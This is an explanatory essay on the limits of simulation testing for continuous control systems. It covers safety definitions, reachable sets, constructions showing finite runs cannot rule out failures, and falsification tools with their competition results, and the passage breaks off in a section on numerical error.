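# Why simulation testing cannot prove a continuous control system safe

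## Control systems, trajectories and what "safe" means

A control system is a device or program that measures a process and acts on it to keep it near a desired condition. A thermostat switches a heater on and off to hold a room near a set temperature, and an automatic insulin pump doses a person with type 1 diabetes according to their blood sugar level. Failures in some of these systems can kill people, so engineers check the designs before use, most often by simulation. An engineer writes equations for the process and the controller, picks a starting condition, and has a computer calculate what follows. Temperature and blood sugar vary continuously, so there are infinitely many starting conditions, and each simulation covers only one. A finite number of simulations can therefore reveal a failure but cannot, without further information, show that none exists. Stating this claim exactly and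 finding its exceptions requires some terms from control theory, the mathematical study of such systems.

### State, feedback and the closed loop

The *state* of a system is the list of numbers that determines how the system will evolve. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2008) use the planets as an example. Anyone who knows the planets' current positions and velocities can predict their motion without knowing their past. The state of a swinging pendulum is two numbers, its angle and its angular velocity. The angle alone is not enough, because a pendulum pointing straight down may be at rest or at the fastest point of its swing.

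A *differential equation* gives the rate at which the state changes. Its simplest form is dx/dt = f(x), where x is the state, dx/dt is its rate of change over time, and f is a rule that assigns a rate to every state. Engineers call the object under control the plant. The rate at which its state changes also depends on the controller's action a, so the equation becomes dx/dt = f(x, a).

The controller's action in turn depends on the state, by some rule a = α(x). Åström and Murray's early example of such feedback is the governor on a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, a pair of spinning balls swings outward and closes the throttle, which slows the engine and brings the balls back in. Because the engine and governor affect each other, an engineer has to analyse them together. The *closed loop* is the plant and its controller as one system. Substituting α(x) for a again gives an equation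 of the form dx/dt = F(x), with no action left to choose.

A very small closed loop is enough to show the whole difficulty. Its state is a single number x, the displacement from a desired position at 0. A destabilising force x³ pushes the state away from 0, and a controller pushes back with −x. ("Force" is loose here: both terms set the speed of x directly.) Together they give

dx/dt = x³ − x.

Without the controller, x would run away from every start except 0. With it, x shrinks from any start between 0 and 1, because the cube of x is smaller than x and the controller's term is therefore the larger one. Above 1 the cube is larger and x grows, while at exactly 1 the two terms cancel. Starts below 0 behave symmetrically. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) uses this equation to teach the idea of a region of attraction, the set of starts from which a system settles to a given resting point.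 For the resting point 0, this region is the interval between −1 and 1, without the endpoints.

Controllers that work only near their target are common. Engineers often replace a nonlinear equation with its straight-line approximation around the target and design a controller for that approximation. *State Feedback Stabilization*, a set of lecture slides from the French research laboratory LAAS, covers this method using the similar plant x² + a. The method's guarantee holds only for small enough x.

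### Trajectories and their exact formula

A *trajectory* is the exact path of states that follows from one initial state. For most closed loops nobody can write it down as a formula, but the cubic system is simple enough. Take any start x₀ other than 0 and substitute u = 1/x². By the chain rule,

du/dt = −(2/x³) · dx/dt = −(2/x³)(x³ − x) = −2 + 2/x² = 2(u − 1).

The quantity u − 1 therefore changes at twice its own size, which means exponentially:

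u(t) = 1 + (1/x₀² − 1) · e^(2t), and x(t) = ±1/√u(t), with the sign of x₀.

The behaviour of x depends on the sign of the bracket. If x₀ is between −1 and 1, the bracket is positive, so u grows without limit and x settles to 0. If x₀ is 1 or −1, the bracket is zero and x stays where it is. If x₀ is below −1 or above 1, the bracket is negative, so u falls to zero in finite time, and x becomes infinite at that moment.

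| Start | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.605 | 0.269 | 0.102 |
| 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.949 | 0.744 |
| 1.001 | 1.007 | 1.059 | 2.268 |

For the start 1.001, the bracket is 1/1.002001 − 1 = −0.001997. The state reaches 2 when u = 1/4, which means e^(2t) = 0.75/0.001997 ≈ 375.6 and t ≈ 2.96 seconds. It diverges when u = 0, which means e^(2t) = 1/0.001997 ≈ 500.7 and t ≈ 3.11 seconds. For the first two seconds, this trajectory stays almost as close to 1 as the one from 0.999, but a second later it has passed 2 and is about to diverge.

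Åström and Murray call such a blow-up a finite escape time. Their example is dx/dt = x² with x(0) = 1, whose solution 1/(1 − t) goes to infinity as t approaches 1. They also show that a differential equation can have several solutions from the same starting state. Under dx/dt = 2√x, a state at 0 can stay there for any length of time and then leave, so the trajectory from 0 is not unique.

The usual protection against this is a *Lipschitz constant*, a number bounding how much a function's value can change per unit change in its input. For x³ − x, the constant is 11 for x between −2 and 2, since the slope 3x² − 1 never exceeds 11 there. No single constant covers all x, because the slope keeps growing. According to lecture notes from Seoul National University, a constant that holds locally guarantees exactly one solution from each start for some length of time, while a constant that holds everywhere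 guarantees it for all time. The cubic system has only local constants, so each start has exactly one trajectory, which may end in a blow-up.

### What a simulation run computes

A *simulation run* is a computer's approximation of one trajectory over a finite time. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (Maler, 2014) describes picking one initial condition and one pattern of outside disturbance, computing the trajectory by numerical integration, and observing whether it behaves properly. Numerical integration advances the state in small time steps. The crudest version, Euler's method, assumes the rate of change stays constant during each step of length h, so the next state is x + h(x³ − x).

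A simulation run only approximates the true trajectory, and the error can hide a failure. From a start of 1.001 with steps of 0.1 second, Euler's method gives 1.0012003 after one step, while the exact value is 1.0012218. That error is tiny, but in this system errors near 1 grow. After 30 steps, at three seconds, the run is at about 1.34, while the true trajectory has reached 2.27. The run does not pass 2 until 3.4 seconds, so an engineer who stopped it at three seconds and checked for values of 2 or more would pass a start that fails. Smaller steps and better integration methods shrink this error, and most of the argument about simulation holds even if every run is exact, because there are still infinitely many starts.

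### The definition of safety

Three more items turn a closed loop into a safety question. The *initial set* contains all the states from which the system may start. The *unsafe set* contains the states that it must never reach. The *horizon* T is the length of time over which one examines the behaviour. The system is *safe* over the horizon T if

for every initial state x₀ in the initial set, and for every time t from 0 to T, the state x(t) on the trajectory from x₀ lies outside the unsafe set.

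A system is unsafe if at least one initial state has a trajectory that enters the unsafe set at any time up to T. Such an initial state is a *counterexample*, and *falsification* is the search for one using deliberately chosen simulation runs.

Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan's *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems* defines the two tasks in the same way, verification with "for all" and falsification with "there is some". Its definitions also cover inputs from the environment, such as gusts of wind or a patient's meals. A system with disturbances is safe only if every trajectory avoids the unsafe states under every admissible disturbance, so there are infinitely many disturbances to consider as well as infinitely many starting states. The cubic system has no disturbances, so only its starting state varies.

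Two settings of this system give one unsafe case and one safe case.

**Setting A.** The initial set is the interval [−1, 1.001], and the unsafe set is every x of 2 or more. The start 1.001 is a counterexample, because its trajectory reaches 2 after about 2.96 seconds. Every other start above 1 also reaches 2 eventually, but no start from −1 to 1 does. The starts above 1 fill 0.001 of an interval 2.001 long, about one part in two thousand, so a modest number of random starts will probably miss them.

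In **Setting B**, the initial set is [−0.9, 0.9] and the unsafe set is every x with |x| ≥ 1. By the exact formula, u grows from every start in the initial set except 0, so |x| shrinks. The trajectory from 0 stays at 0. Since |x| never exceeds 0.9 on any trajectory, the system is safe over every horizon.

Safety depends on the time horizon as well as on the sets. Setting A is safe over two seconds, because even the fastest trajectory has reached no more than 1.06 by then. Over three seconds it is unsafe, although only trajectories that start at about 1.00093 or above reach 2 in time. As the horizon lengthens, the range of unsafe starting points extends down towards 1 but never includes it. The definition still works despite the blow-up at 3.11 seconds, because a trajectory that escapes to positive infinity must pass 2 first, so it is enough to check the trajectory for as long as it exists.

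*Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen and Sankaranarayanan) gives practical reasons for checking safety only up to a finite time horizon. Engineers often know that any failure will appear within a certain time, some models stop being valid after a while, and safety over unlimited time is often harder to determine.

Every such verdict concerns the equations. Mitchell notes in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* that safety analysis deals with the mathematical model representing a system. If the real destabilising force is stronger than x³, we may learn little about the machine from a flawless proof about x³ − x.

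### The reachable set

The definition of safety runs through the starts one at a time. An equivalent form gathers everything into one object. The *reachable set* contains every state that some trajectory from the initial set visits within the horizon. If it has no state in common with the unsafe set, then no trajectory enters the unsafe set, and the converse holds as well. So

the system is safe over the horizon exactly when the reachable set and the unsafe set do not meet.

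Mitchell proves this equivalence for a broad class of systems, assuming that each starting state has a unique trajectory. He uses "reach set" for the states that trajectories occupy at one moment and "reach tube" for the states they visit at any time up to then. The reachable set defined above is his reach tube. Checking only the final moment would miss a car that drifts into the oncoming lane and back.

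In setting B the reachable set is [−0.9, 0.9] for every horizon, which is 0.1 away from the unsafe set on each side. In setting A, to two decimals, it is [−1, 1.06] after two seconds and [−1, 2.27] after three, and the latter overlaps the unsafe set.

These sets are easy to write down only because the cubic system has an exact formula. For most systems, the best one can compute is an *over-approximation*, a set guaranteed to contain every reachable state and possibly others. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, neither does the reachable set, so the extra states don't invalidate a proof of safety. For example, suppose a tool that works with whole sets of states returns [−0.95, 0.95] for setting B. This proves setting B safe, even though no trajectory reaches 0.94.

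Suppose instead that the computed set is [−1.2, 1.2]. This is still a correct over-approximation, but it overlaps the unsafe set. In this example the overlap consists entirely of extra states that the system never reaches. Because the computed set alone can't show this, the right conclusion is "unknown". Lecturers at the University of Illinois (2026) draw the same situation, a safe system whose computed set touches the unsafe region. Chen and Sankaranarayanan add that an over-approximation cannot supply a concrete counterexample either, because it doesn't distinguish the states that real trajectories visit from the extra ones.

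A method is *sound* if it never declares an unsafe system safe. Declaring a system safe when an over-approximation avoids the unsafe set is sound, by the argument about larger sets. Declaring it safe when none of a hundred simulations fails is unsound, because setting A can pass that check with a three-second horizon. A sound method may still rarely or never reach a verdict. For example, a program that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless.

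### Systems that switch

Many controllers change their behaviour abruptly. A *hybrid system* combines continuous motion with sudden switches of mode. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan describe a house whose heater turns off when the room is 5 degrees above the reference temperature and turns on when it is 5 degrees below. Between those limits, the same temperature may be rising or falling, depending on whether the heater is on. The state must therefore include the mode, and Mitchell writes it as a pair consisting of the mode and the continuous quantities. The definitions of trajectory, safety and reachable set then apply unchanged.

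The insulin pump is a system of this kind, since its controller switches between several levels of insulin according to the measured blood sugar. Chen and Sankaranarayanan show computed over-approximations for two versions of one dosing algorithm over 24 hours. For the first version, the whole set stays below 260 milligrams per decilitre, which proves that bound for the model. For the second, the analysis could not prove the bound. The over-approximation alone cannot show whether some patient in the model would go above 260 or whether only the extra states do.

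## Why finitely many runs leave the question open

An engineer could try to settle the insulin question by simulating the second dosing algorithm for 24 hours on each of a thousand patients from the model and looking for a blood sugar above 260. Finding one in an accurate run would show that the bound fails, but finding none in all thousand runs would not show that it holds.

1. A system is safe only if the trajectory from every initial state avoids the unsafe set.
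2. A simulation run checks the trajectory from one initial state.
3. The initial set contains uncountably many states (no list could hold them all, not even an infinite one), so finitely many runs leave almost all of them unchecked.
4. Unless we know something more about the dynamics, the checked states tell us nothing about the unchecked ones.

Finitely many clean runs do not prove that a system is safe, but a single run that enters the unsafe set can prove that it is unsafe, because safety is a claim about every state. That run has to be accurate enough, since if it enters the unsafe set by less than its numerical error, the true trajectory may have stayed outside.

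People who write testing software tend to avoid calling a system safe just because their tests found no failure. Dang, Donzé and colleagues, in *Sensitive State-Space Exploration*, describe a search program with two possible answers, "unsafe" and "no violation found". Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) are less careful in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, which searches for collisions between simulated ships. In their account of safety validation, a system counts as safe if a finite exploration finds no failure, or if the estimated probability of failure is acceptably low. That may be a sensible rule for deciding when to stop testing, but meeting it does not prove the system safe, and the same paper acknowledges that a search for counterexamples gives no formal proof.

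### How much one run covers

Premise 1 is the definition of safety. Premise 2 is slightly too strong, because a run checks a little more than its own starting state. In setting B, the trajectory from 0.9 passes through 0.605 after one second. The rate of change depends only on the state, so from then on this trajectory is identical to the one that starts at 0.605. A three-second run from 0.9 therefore also checks the starting state 0.605 for two seconds, and every starting state in between for two to three seconds.

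With one state variable this helps, because a single run covers a whole interval of starting states. With two, a run traces a curve through a plane, and a curve has no area. With three, the curve has no volume, and neither do a thousand curves together, so premise 3 still holds. Kapinski, Deshmukh and colleagues (2016), in *Simulation-Based Approaches for Verification of Embedded Control Systems*, write that however many tests an engineer performs, the system remains "almost everywhere, untested".

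The gaps between runs also widen quickly as the number of state variables grows. Donzé and Maler, in *Systematic Simulation using Sensitivity Analysis*, measure the coverage of a set of starts by its largest gap, meaning the greatest distance from any state in the initial set to the nearest sampled one. They scale the initial set to a cube with sides of length 1, and they take the distance between two states to be the largest difference in any one coordinate. The best arrangement cuts the cube into equal cells and puts a run at the centre of each. For a thousand runs, their formula gives these gaps:

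| State variables | Cells along each side | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 |

A single run from the middle of the cube also leaves a gap of 0.5, so by this measure a thousand runs of a system with ten state variables cover the cube no better than one run does.

### Disturbances and unlimited time

Disturbances multiply the cases further, because a disturbance such as a patient's meals is a function of time rather than a number. Maler points out that there are uncountably many possible disturbances. Even if the disturbance could take only two values and change only once every 15 minutes, a 24-hour run would have 96 steps, which gives 2⁹⁶ possible disturbances, about 8 × 10²⁸, for each patient.

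When the requirement has no time limit, the length of the runs causes a separate problem. In the cubic system, a trajectory that starts one trillionth above 1 has only reached about 1.0005 after ten seconds, so its plot looks flat. It fails by passing 2 after about 13.3 seconds. For small ε, a start at 1 + ε takes about ½ ln(0.375/ε) seconds to reach 2, so every thousandfold reduction in ε delays the failure by another 3.5 seconds. For any length of run, some starts fail only after it ends.

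### Dijkstra's multiplier and the finiteness of digital states

The best-known version of the argument is about digital machines, where the number of cases is finite. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), Edsger Dijkstra considered a computer at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Each factor has 2²⁷ possible values, so there are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, about 18 million billion. One multiplication took some tens of microseconds, and Dijkstra estimated that trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. At 20 microseconds each, it would take about 11,400.

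Over its working life the circuit will perform a negligible fraction of those multiplications, but its users need all of them to be right because nobody knows in advance which ones will come up. Likewise, an aircraft controller will meet only finitely many initial states before the aircraft is retired, and its designers can't know which.

Dijkstra argues that as long as testers treat the multiplier as a black box, only feeding it inputs and watching what it does, they can only sample its behavior and may miss whole classes of critical cases. He therefore proposes using its internal structure. His well-known remark that testing can reveal a program's bugs but can never prove that it has none comes at the end of that discussion, as a corollary.

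Dijkstra's claim that testing cannot show the absence of bugs is false without his condition that the program is treated as a black box. Hillel Wayne lists the exceptions in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If a function accepts only a few inputs, one can test them all. One can also divide the inputs into classes, prove that if the function is correct for one member of a class it is correct for all of them, and then test one member of each. The second method requires knowledge of the function's structure, so it is consistent with Dijkstra's claim.

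A computer stores every number with finitely many digits, so a simulator can start from only finitely many states. One objection to the argument about continuous systems is therefore that we could run the simulator from all of them.

This is feasible for the cubic system. The common 32-bit number format has about 2.1 billion values between −1 and 1.001, and at a millisecond per run, one computer would get through them in 25 days. It isn't feasible for more complicated systems. Dang and colleagues test their program on a simplified helicopter whose state has six numbers. If each has 2.1 billion possible values, there are about 10⁵⁶ states. Testing only a thousand values of each number would still require 10¹⁸ runs, which would take a million computers 32 years at the same speed.

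Even a run from every state the simulator can store would test only the simulator's arithmetic. The differential equation also has trajectories that start between the stored numbers. Rounding can hide a difference that matters. An instrument that records three decimals logs both 0.9996 and 1.0004 as 1.000, but the cubic system settles to 0 from the first and reaches 2 after 3.4 seconds from the second.

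### A second system that fits all the runs

Clean runs alone don't justify expecting the unchecked starting states to behave like the checked ones near them (premise 4). The proof is that, for any finite set of clean runs, one can build a second system that is unsafe but would have produced exactly the same runs.

The closed loop's rule F is a vector field, which can be pictured as an arrow at every state showing which way the state moves and how fast. The construction below assumes that the system has three or more state variables, that the initial set has some volume, and that N recorded runs all stayed out of the unsafe set. For now, it also treats the runs as exact trajectories.

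1. Choose an initial state p that lies on none of the recorded curves. One must exist, because N curves have no volume and the initial set does.
2. Draw a smooth path from p to a state q inside the unsafe set, without touching any recorded curve or crossing itself. In three dimensions the curves are like threads hanging in a room, and finitely many threads can't wall off a part of the room. A lemma in *n-transitivity of bisection groups of a Lie groupoid* (2016) covers the general case: taking away finitely many pieces that have at least two dimensions fewer than the space leaves the space connected.
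3. Surround the path with a tube so thin that it misses every recorded curve. The path and the curves have finite length and don't touch, so there is some positive distance between them.
4. Change the arrows inside the tube so that they carry the state along the path, and leave all the others alone.

The change has to be gradual, or the result won't be a well-behaved differential equation. The standard tool is a bump function β, a smooth function that equals 1 on the path and 0 outside the tube. Benedetti (2019), in *Lectures on Differential Topology*, treats such functions as a typical example of how flexible smooth maps are. If V is a smooth field inside the tube that points along the path, the altered field is

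G(x) = (1 − β(x)) · F(x) + β(x) · V(x).

G equals F outside the tube, where all the recorded curves lie, so each curve solves the new equation as well as the old one. If F is locally Lipschitz, so is G, and only one trajectory leaves each starting point. The altered system therefore reproduces all N runs. But G equals V on the path, so the trajectory from p follows the path into the unsafe set. Someone who has only the N runs cannot tell whether they came from F or G.

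Actual runs are approximations, which makes the construction easier because a simulator evaluates the field at only finitely many states. If the tube misses those states too, the simulator's output for the altered system exactly matches its output for the original.

A tube in a real example need not be long or change abruptly. One such example consists of three independent copies of setting B, with state (x, y, z), where each coordinate follows the cubic equation. The initial set is the cube where all three coordinates lie between −0.9 and 0.9. A state is unsafe if any coordinate is 1 or more in absolute value. This system is safe over every horizon, for the same reason as setting B.

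Suppose someone chooses any 1,000 starts in the cube. The face x = 0.9 can be divided into 32 × 32 = 1,024 squares, each about 0.056 wide. Behind each square, inside the cube, lies a shallow box of initial states. With only 1,000 starts, at least 24 of these boxes are empty. If p is the centre of a square whose box is empty, then a tube of radius 0.008 running from p straight out to x = 1 misses all 1,000 runs. This is because every trajectory that starts near this face moves inwards, away from it, and drifts sideways so little as it does so that only one starting in the box could pass within 0.008 of p.

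If the altered field pushes x outwards at 0.1 per second inside the tube, the trajectory from p becomes unsafe after one second, but all 1,000 recorded runs are unchanged.

On the axis of the tube, x grows at 0.1 per second, which is not unusually fast, since the unaltered system changes x at up to 0.38 per second. But the field changes unusually abruptly, because only 0.008 to the side of the axis x shrinks at 0.171 per second. Somewhere between, the field must have a slope of at least 34, while the slope of x³ − x never exceeds 2 in absolute value between −1 and 1. An engineer who knew beforehand that no slope could exceed 10 could rule this tube out. The 1,000 runs can't establish that limit, because they are the same with or without the tube.

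### The limits of the construction

The general construction needs enough state variables and enough speed. With two variables it can fail, because a recorded run that forms a closed loop separates the states inside it from those outside. With one variable, a trajectory can't go around a recorded run at all. Liu, Lü and Zuazua (2026) explain in *Autonomous Flows* that two distinct trajectories can't meet, so on a line they keep their order. If one run starts at each end of an interval, every trajectory that starts between them stays between them, so two runs are enough for some one-variable systems.

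Speed matters because the trajectory from p has to reach the unsafe set within the horizon. If the state can't move faster than some known limit, every start farther from the unsafe set than that limit times the horizon is safe, and no simulation is needed to show it. The limit is again knowledge that doesn't come from the runs.

The same paper contains a theorem that reaches a similar result by another route and needs only two state variables. Suppose a log records only where each of N runs began and where it was T seconds later, and we add one invented entry in which an unsampled start leads to an unsafe state. If no two entries share a start or an end point, Liu and colleagues prove that a single field, unchanging in time, fits all N + 1 entries exactly. They also show that this field can be a finite sum of the simple units used in many neural networks, each of which is zero on one side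 of a boundary and grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary on the other. The theorem is weaker than the tube in one respect, because it matches only the end points of the runs and not the paths between them.

Their paper also shows that no unchanging field can send each of two separate balls of states into a smaller ball at the centre of the other, however long it runs. One can route any finite number of points at will, but not whole neighbourhoods of a size fixed in advance. This is consistent with the cube example, where the tube had to be thin.

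Real aircraft may have no hidden tube of unsafe trajectories, but the reasons for thinking so come from aerodynamics and from reading the controller's code, not from the simulation runs.

### A thousand runs of setting A

Setting A has a small failing region that nobody had to plant. A start drawn at random, with every part of the initial set equally likely, misses the starts above 1 with probability 1 − 0.001/2.001, or about 0.9995. The probability that a thousand independent draws all miss is

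0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

So an engineer who makes a thousand random runs of this unsafe system has a 61% chance of seeing no failures, assuming each run lasts about ten seconds, long enough for nearly all failures to appear. With the three-second horizon, fewer starts fail in time, and the chance of seeing none rises to about 97%. A thousand runs without a failure give a probabilistic upper bound on the share of starts that fail, but that bound is never zero.

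Regular spacing is not obviously better. With a thousand starts at the centres of a thousand equal cells, the arrangement with the smallest gaps, the highest start is 0.9999995, just under 1, and all thousand runs are clean however long they last. With 1,001 starts at the centres of 1,001 cells, the highest is 1.0000005, and that run reaches 2 after about 6.8 seconds. Using one more run changes the result from no failures to one, and nothing in the thousand-run test hints at this. An engineer who tried the end point, 1.001, would have found a failure with a single run.

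### "Nature is continuous"

The most serious objection to premise 4 is that physical systems don't behave arbitrarily, since small changes in the starting conditions produce small changes in the outcome. According to *Introduction to Validation and Verification in Autonomy*, the behaviour of traditional mechanical products such as cars and airplanes shows "continuity and monotonicity" (monotonicity means, roughly, that more of the cause never produces less of the effect). This greatly narrows the range of situations testers have to explore.

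Continuity does guarantee, for the cubic system too, that if a run stays clear of the unsafe set, all starts close enough to its own are safe over the same horizon. But the record of the run doesn't show how close they must be. In setting A, three-second runs from 0 and 1 both stay exactly where they began, so both records are flat lines far from the unsafe set. Every start up to a distance of 1 from 0 is safe, but above 1 the safe starts extend only 0.00093. Over ten seconds they extend less than a billionth, because the margin shrinks about sevenfold with each extra second.

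Finding the margin requires a bound on how quickly neighbouring trajectories can separate. With that bound, finitely many runs can cover the whole initial set, and Donzé and Maler build a verification method on this idea. The bound has to come from a source other than the runs. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that draw guarantees from recorded data, and sorts the guarantees into those that are statistical, those that rely on Lipschitz continuity, and those that exploit some known structure of the system.

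Monotonicity doesn't remove the need for a rate bound, at least when there are disturbances. The method in *Trajectory-based Safety of Monotone Systems* (2026) certifies unknown monotone systems from their trajectories, but the user must already know Lipschitz constants. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) presents a method that needs recorded trajectories and at least one valid Lipschitz constant. The paper argues that this takes much less effort than modelling the full dynamics, but concedes that the constant makes the method "not completely model-free".

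## What simulation does well: finding failures

A thousand random three-second runs of setting A have about a 97% chance of missing every failing start. A search that uses the result of each run to choose the next start can find a failing start in three runs. The search needs a number for how close each run came to failing, which falsification tools calculate from the safety requirement.

### Turning a requirement into a score

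The engineer first writes the requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. For setting A with a three-second horizon, the formula is G[0,3](x < 2), where G stands for "globally". The formula means that x is below 2 at every moment from 0 to 3 seconds.

A plain pass or fail gives a search nothing to follow, since nearly every run passes. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the standard rules for giving each run a number instead, called its robustness:

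- A basic condition h ≥ 0 scores the value of h at that moment. For "x is below 2", h is 2 − x.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "A and B" scores the smaller of the two scores.
- "Always, within a time window" scores the smallest value in the window, and "at some time in the window" scores the largest.

A positive score means the run meets the requirement by that margin, and a negative score means the run violates it. In setting A, the score is 2 minus the highest x on the run.

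The main example is a model of a car with an automatic transmission. The requirement, AT1, is that its speed never exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds, so the score is 120 minus the top speed in that time. The car always starts from rest, and the search varies only the throttle and brake. The tool describes the throttle by seven values spaced evenly over a 50-second run and the brake by three, and draws a smooth curve through each set. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 and a score of 0.42. Full throttle at all seven gives 120.2 and a score of −0.21, which is a violation. Using only ten numbers makes the search manageable, but it also prevents it from finding some failures, such as one that happens only if the driver pumps the pedal every second.

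### One search on setting A

A simple optimiser is enough for setting A. It takes a step and doubles the step if the score fell. If the next step would leave the initial set, it stops at the edge.

| Run | Start | Highest x within 3 s | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.001 | 2.27 | −0.27 |

The step from 0.2 to 0.6 lowered the score, so the optimiser tried to move another 0.8. That would have taken it to 1.4, outside the initial set, so it ran a simulation from the edge, 1.001, and found a counterexample. This was partly luck, because the failing starts lie at the edge. But an optimiser that moved only halfway to the edge each time would also have succeeded, on its 15th run. Setting A is easy because the score falls all the way across the initial set, from 3 at −1 to −0.27 at 1.001, so the optimiser can tell which way to move even from runs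 that come nowhere near failing.

A search gets no such help on the altered cube from the previous section, with its hidden tube. The score there is 1 minus the largest absolute value that any coordinate reaches, so an optimiser soon moves its starts out to the cube's surface. The mouth of the tube covers about one part in 100,000 of that surface, and every start outside it scores exactly 0.1, so the optimiser can't use those scores to find the mouth.

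A score can also mislead when a formula combines quantities of different sizes. Another requirement for the car, AT6a, is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car stays below a speed of 35 for the first 4. Under the rules above, the score is the larger of two numbers, the engine's peak minus 3,000 and 35 minus the car's top speed in those 4 seconds. A run where the engine peaks at 3,400 and the car at 34 scores 400, and so does a run where the engine peaks at 3,400 and the car at 20. The car's speed doesn't affect the score until the search has brought the engine's peak to within a few dozen revolutions per minute of 3,000.

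### Tools and competition results

Two toolboxes from around 2010, S-TaLiRo and Breach, run the simulations, calculate the scores and offer a choice of optimisers. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan list studies that applied falsification to automatic insulin delivery, including one of a pump shutoff controller that had been through outpatient trials. When such a search finds a failure, the engineer can replay and debug that specific case.

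Newer tools differ mostly in how they choose the next run, and the yearly ARCH-COMP competition compares them. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives results for eight tools. Each tool made ten attempts at each requirement, because most of the searches involve chance, with a limit of 1,500 runs per attempt. The table shows how many of the ten attempts found a violation, followed by the mean number of runs the successful attempts needed. In these tests the inputs could change only at fixed times.

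| Requirement | Random inputs | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | ConBO-LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: car below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 10 (30.7) | 8 (472.6) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,131.7) |
| AT2: engine below 4,750 for 10 s | 10 (18.8) | 10 (20.7) | 7 (52.4) | 10 (1) | 10 (13.7) |
| AT6b: like AT6a, but below 50 for 8 s | 10 (472.2) | 10 (53.3) | 10 (252.4) | 9 (316.7) | 6 (782.2) |
| CC2: last two of five cars keep separating to 15 or more | 10 (12.4) | 10 (4.2) | 0 | 10 (1.1) | 10 (14.8) |

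CRLFal trains a neural network by trial and error to choose inputs, and its team gave it only 100 runs per attempt. ForeSee is designed to handle the problem of mismatched sizes by scoring one part of a formula at a time and treating the rest as true or false. GLLMPro prompts a language model, GPT-5, to suggest inputs based on the requirement and the scores so far. ConBO-LS fits a statistical model to past scores and uses it to pick the next input. It had to share its 1,500 runs among all the requirements for a given system, so its figures look worse than they would under the others' rules.

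Guidance can help find failures that random inputs miss. Random inputs never violated AT1, because the throttle has to stay near its maximum with the brake off, and even full throttle exceeds the limit by only 0.2. GLLMPro violated it on the first run every time. It had no earlier scores to use on that run, but its prompt contains the signals' names, and anyone who knows what a throttle does would try a high throttle with the brake off. However, random inputs violated CC2 within about a dozen runs while ForeSee never did, and they violated AT6b more reliably than ConBO-LS did. Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner.

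The steam condenser benchmark shows that a search can find no violation even when violations exist. It requires the pressure to stay between 87 and 87.5 from the 30th to the 35th second. In the 2026 competition, no tool that tried it found a violation. But in the comparison by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, FReaK, which competed in 2025 but not in 2026, found one in all ten attempts, after 45 runs on average. FReaK learns a linear approximation of the system and calculates which states the approximation can reach. Their own tool, which uses a language model, beat the best 2025 entry on 12 of 21 requirements and tied with it on two. Yet with only 100 runs allowed per attempt, it found no violation of the condenser requirement or of three others for which FReaK had found violations in every attempt.

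### What a search promises if it never stops

A guided search can miss a failure that exists. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) uses test requirements for which simulated annealing, a common optimiser, found a violation in 55% to 90% of searches. At the lower end, 45% of searches found nothing, and five independent searches would all miss with a probability of about 2%. But an engineer can calculate this only after learning the success rate. If every search so far has found nothing, that rate might be zero.

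*Sampling-Based Resolution-Complete Algorithms for Safety Falsification of Linear Systems* (Bhatia and Frazzoli, 2008) explains that many search methods are *probabilistically complete*, meaning that if a counterexample exists, they will find one with probability 1 given unlimited time. If a search stops before finding one, the result is inconclusive.

Drawing random starts in setting A has this property, since the failing starts fill an interval of positive length and endless draws will eventually hit it. Even with endless draws, the guarantee depends on that length. If we shorten the horizon to the exact moment when the trajectory from 1.001 touches 2, at about 2.96 seconds, then 1.001 is the only counterexample, and the probability that a uniform random draw ever picks it is zero.

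Bhatia and Frazzoli ask a narrower question so that they can get an answer in finite time. Their algorithms are for systems that move in discrete steps under linear rules, with an outside input. For example, suppose a system has one variable that starts at 0, and each step halves it and adds an input u between −1 and 1. The unsafe set is every state of 1.9 or more.

1. Choose a resolution, such as inputs of at most 0.9 in size, and divide the possible states into cells 0.1 wide.
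2. Search for a run that ends in a given cell using only these weaker inputs.
3. If one exists, full-strength inputs can reach every state in that cell, because the spare 0.1 of input makes up any difference within it. Mark the whole cell as reachable.
4. Continue until the search reaches an unsafe state or can't mark any more cells. There are finitely many cells, so it must stop.

With inputs up to 0.9, the state always stays below 1.8, so the search ends without a violation. This proves that inputs of that size are harmless, but the system is still unsafe, because five inputs of 1 in a row take the state to 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and 1.9375. A search with inputs up to 0.96 could find the failure, since those can push the state almost to 1.92. Bhatia and Frazzoli call a method *resolution-complete* if at every resolution it either finds a violation or proves that the inputs it covers are harmless,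 and the resolutions approach the full range of inputs. If the unsafe set began at 2 instead, no finite number of steps would reach it. The search would find no violation at any resolution, and there would always be a finer one to try.

### When the run itself is wrong

One wrong product from Dijkstra's multiplier proves the circuit is faulty, because the test runs on the circuit itself. A failure in a simulation run may come from numerical error rather than a fault in the control system.

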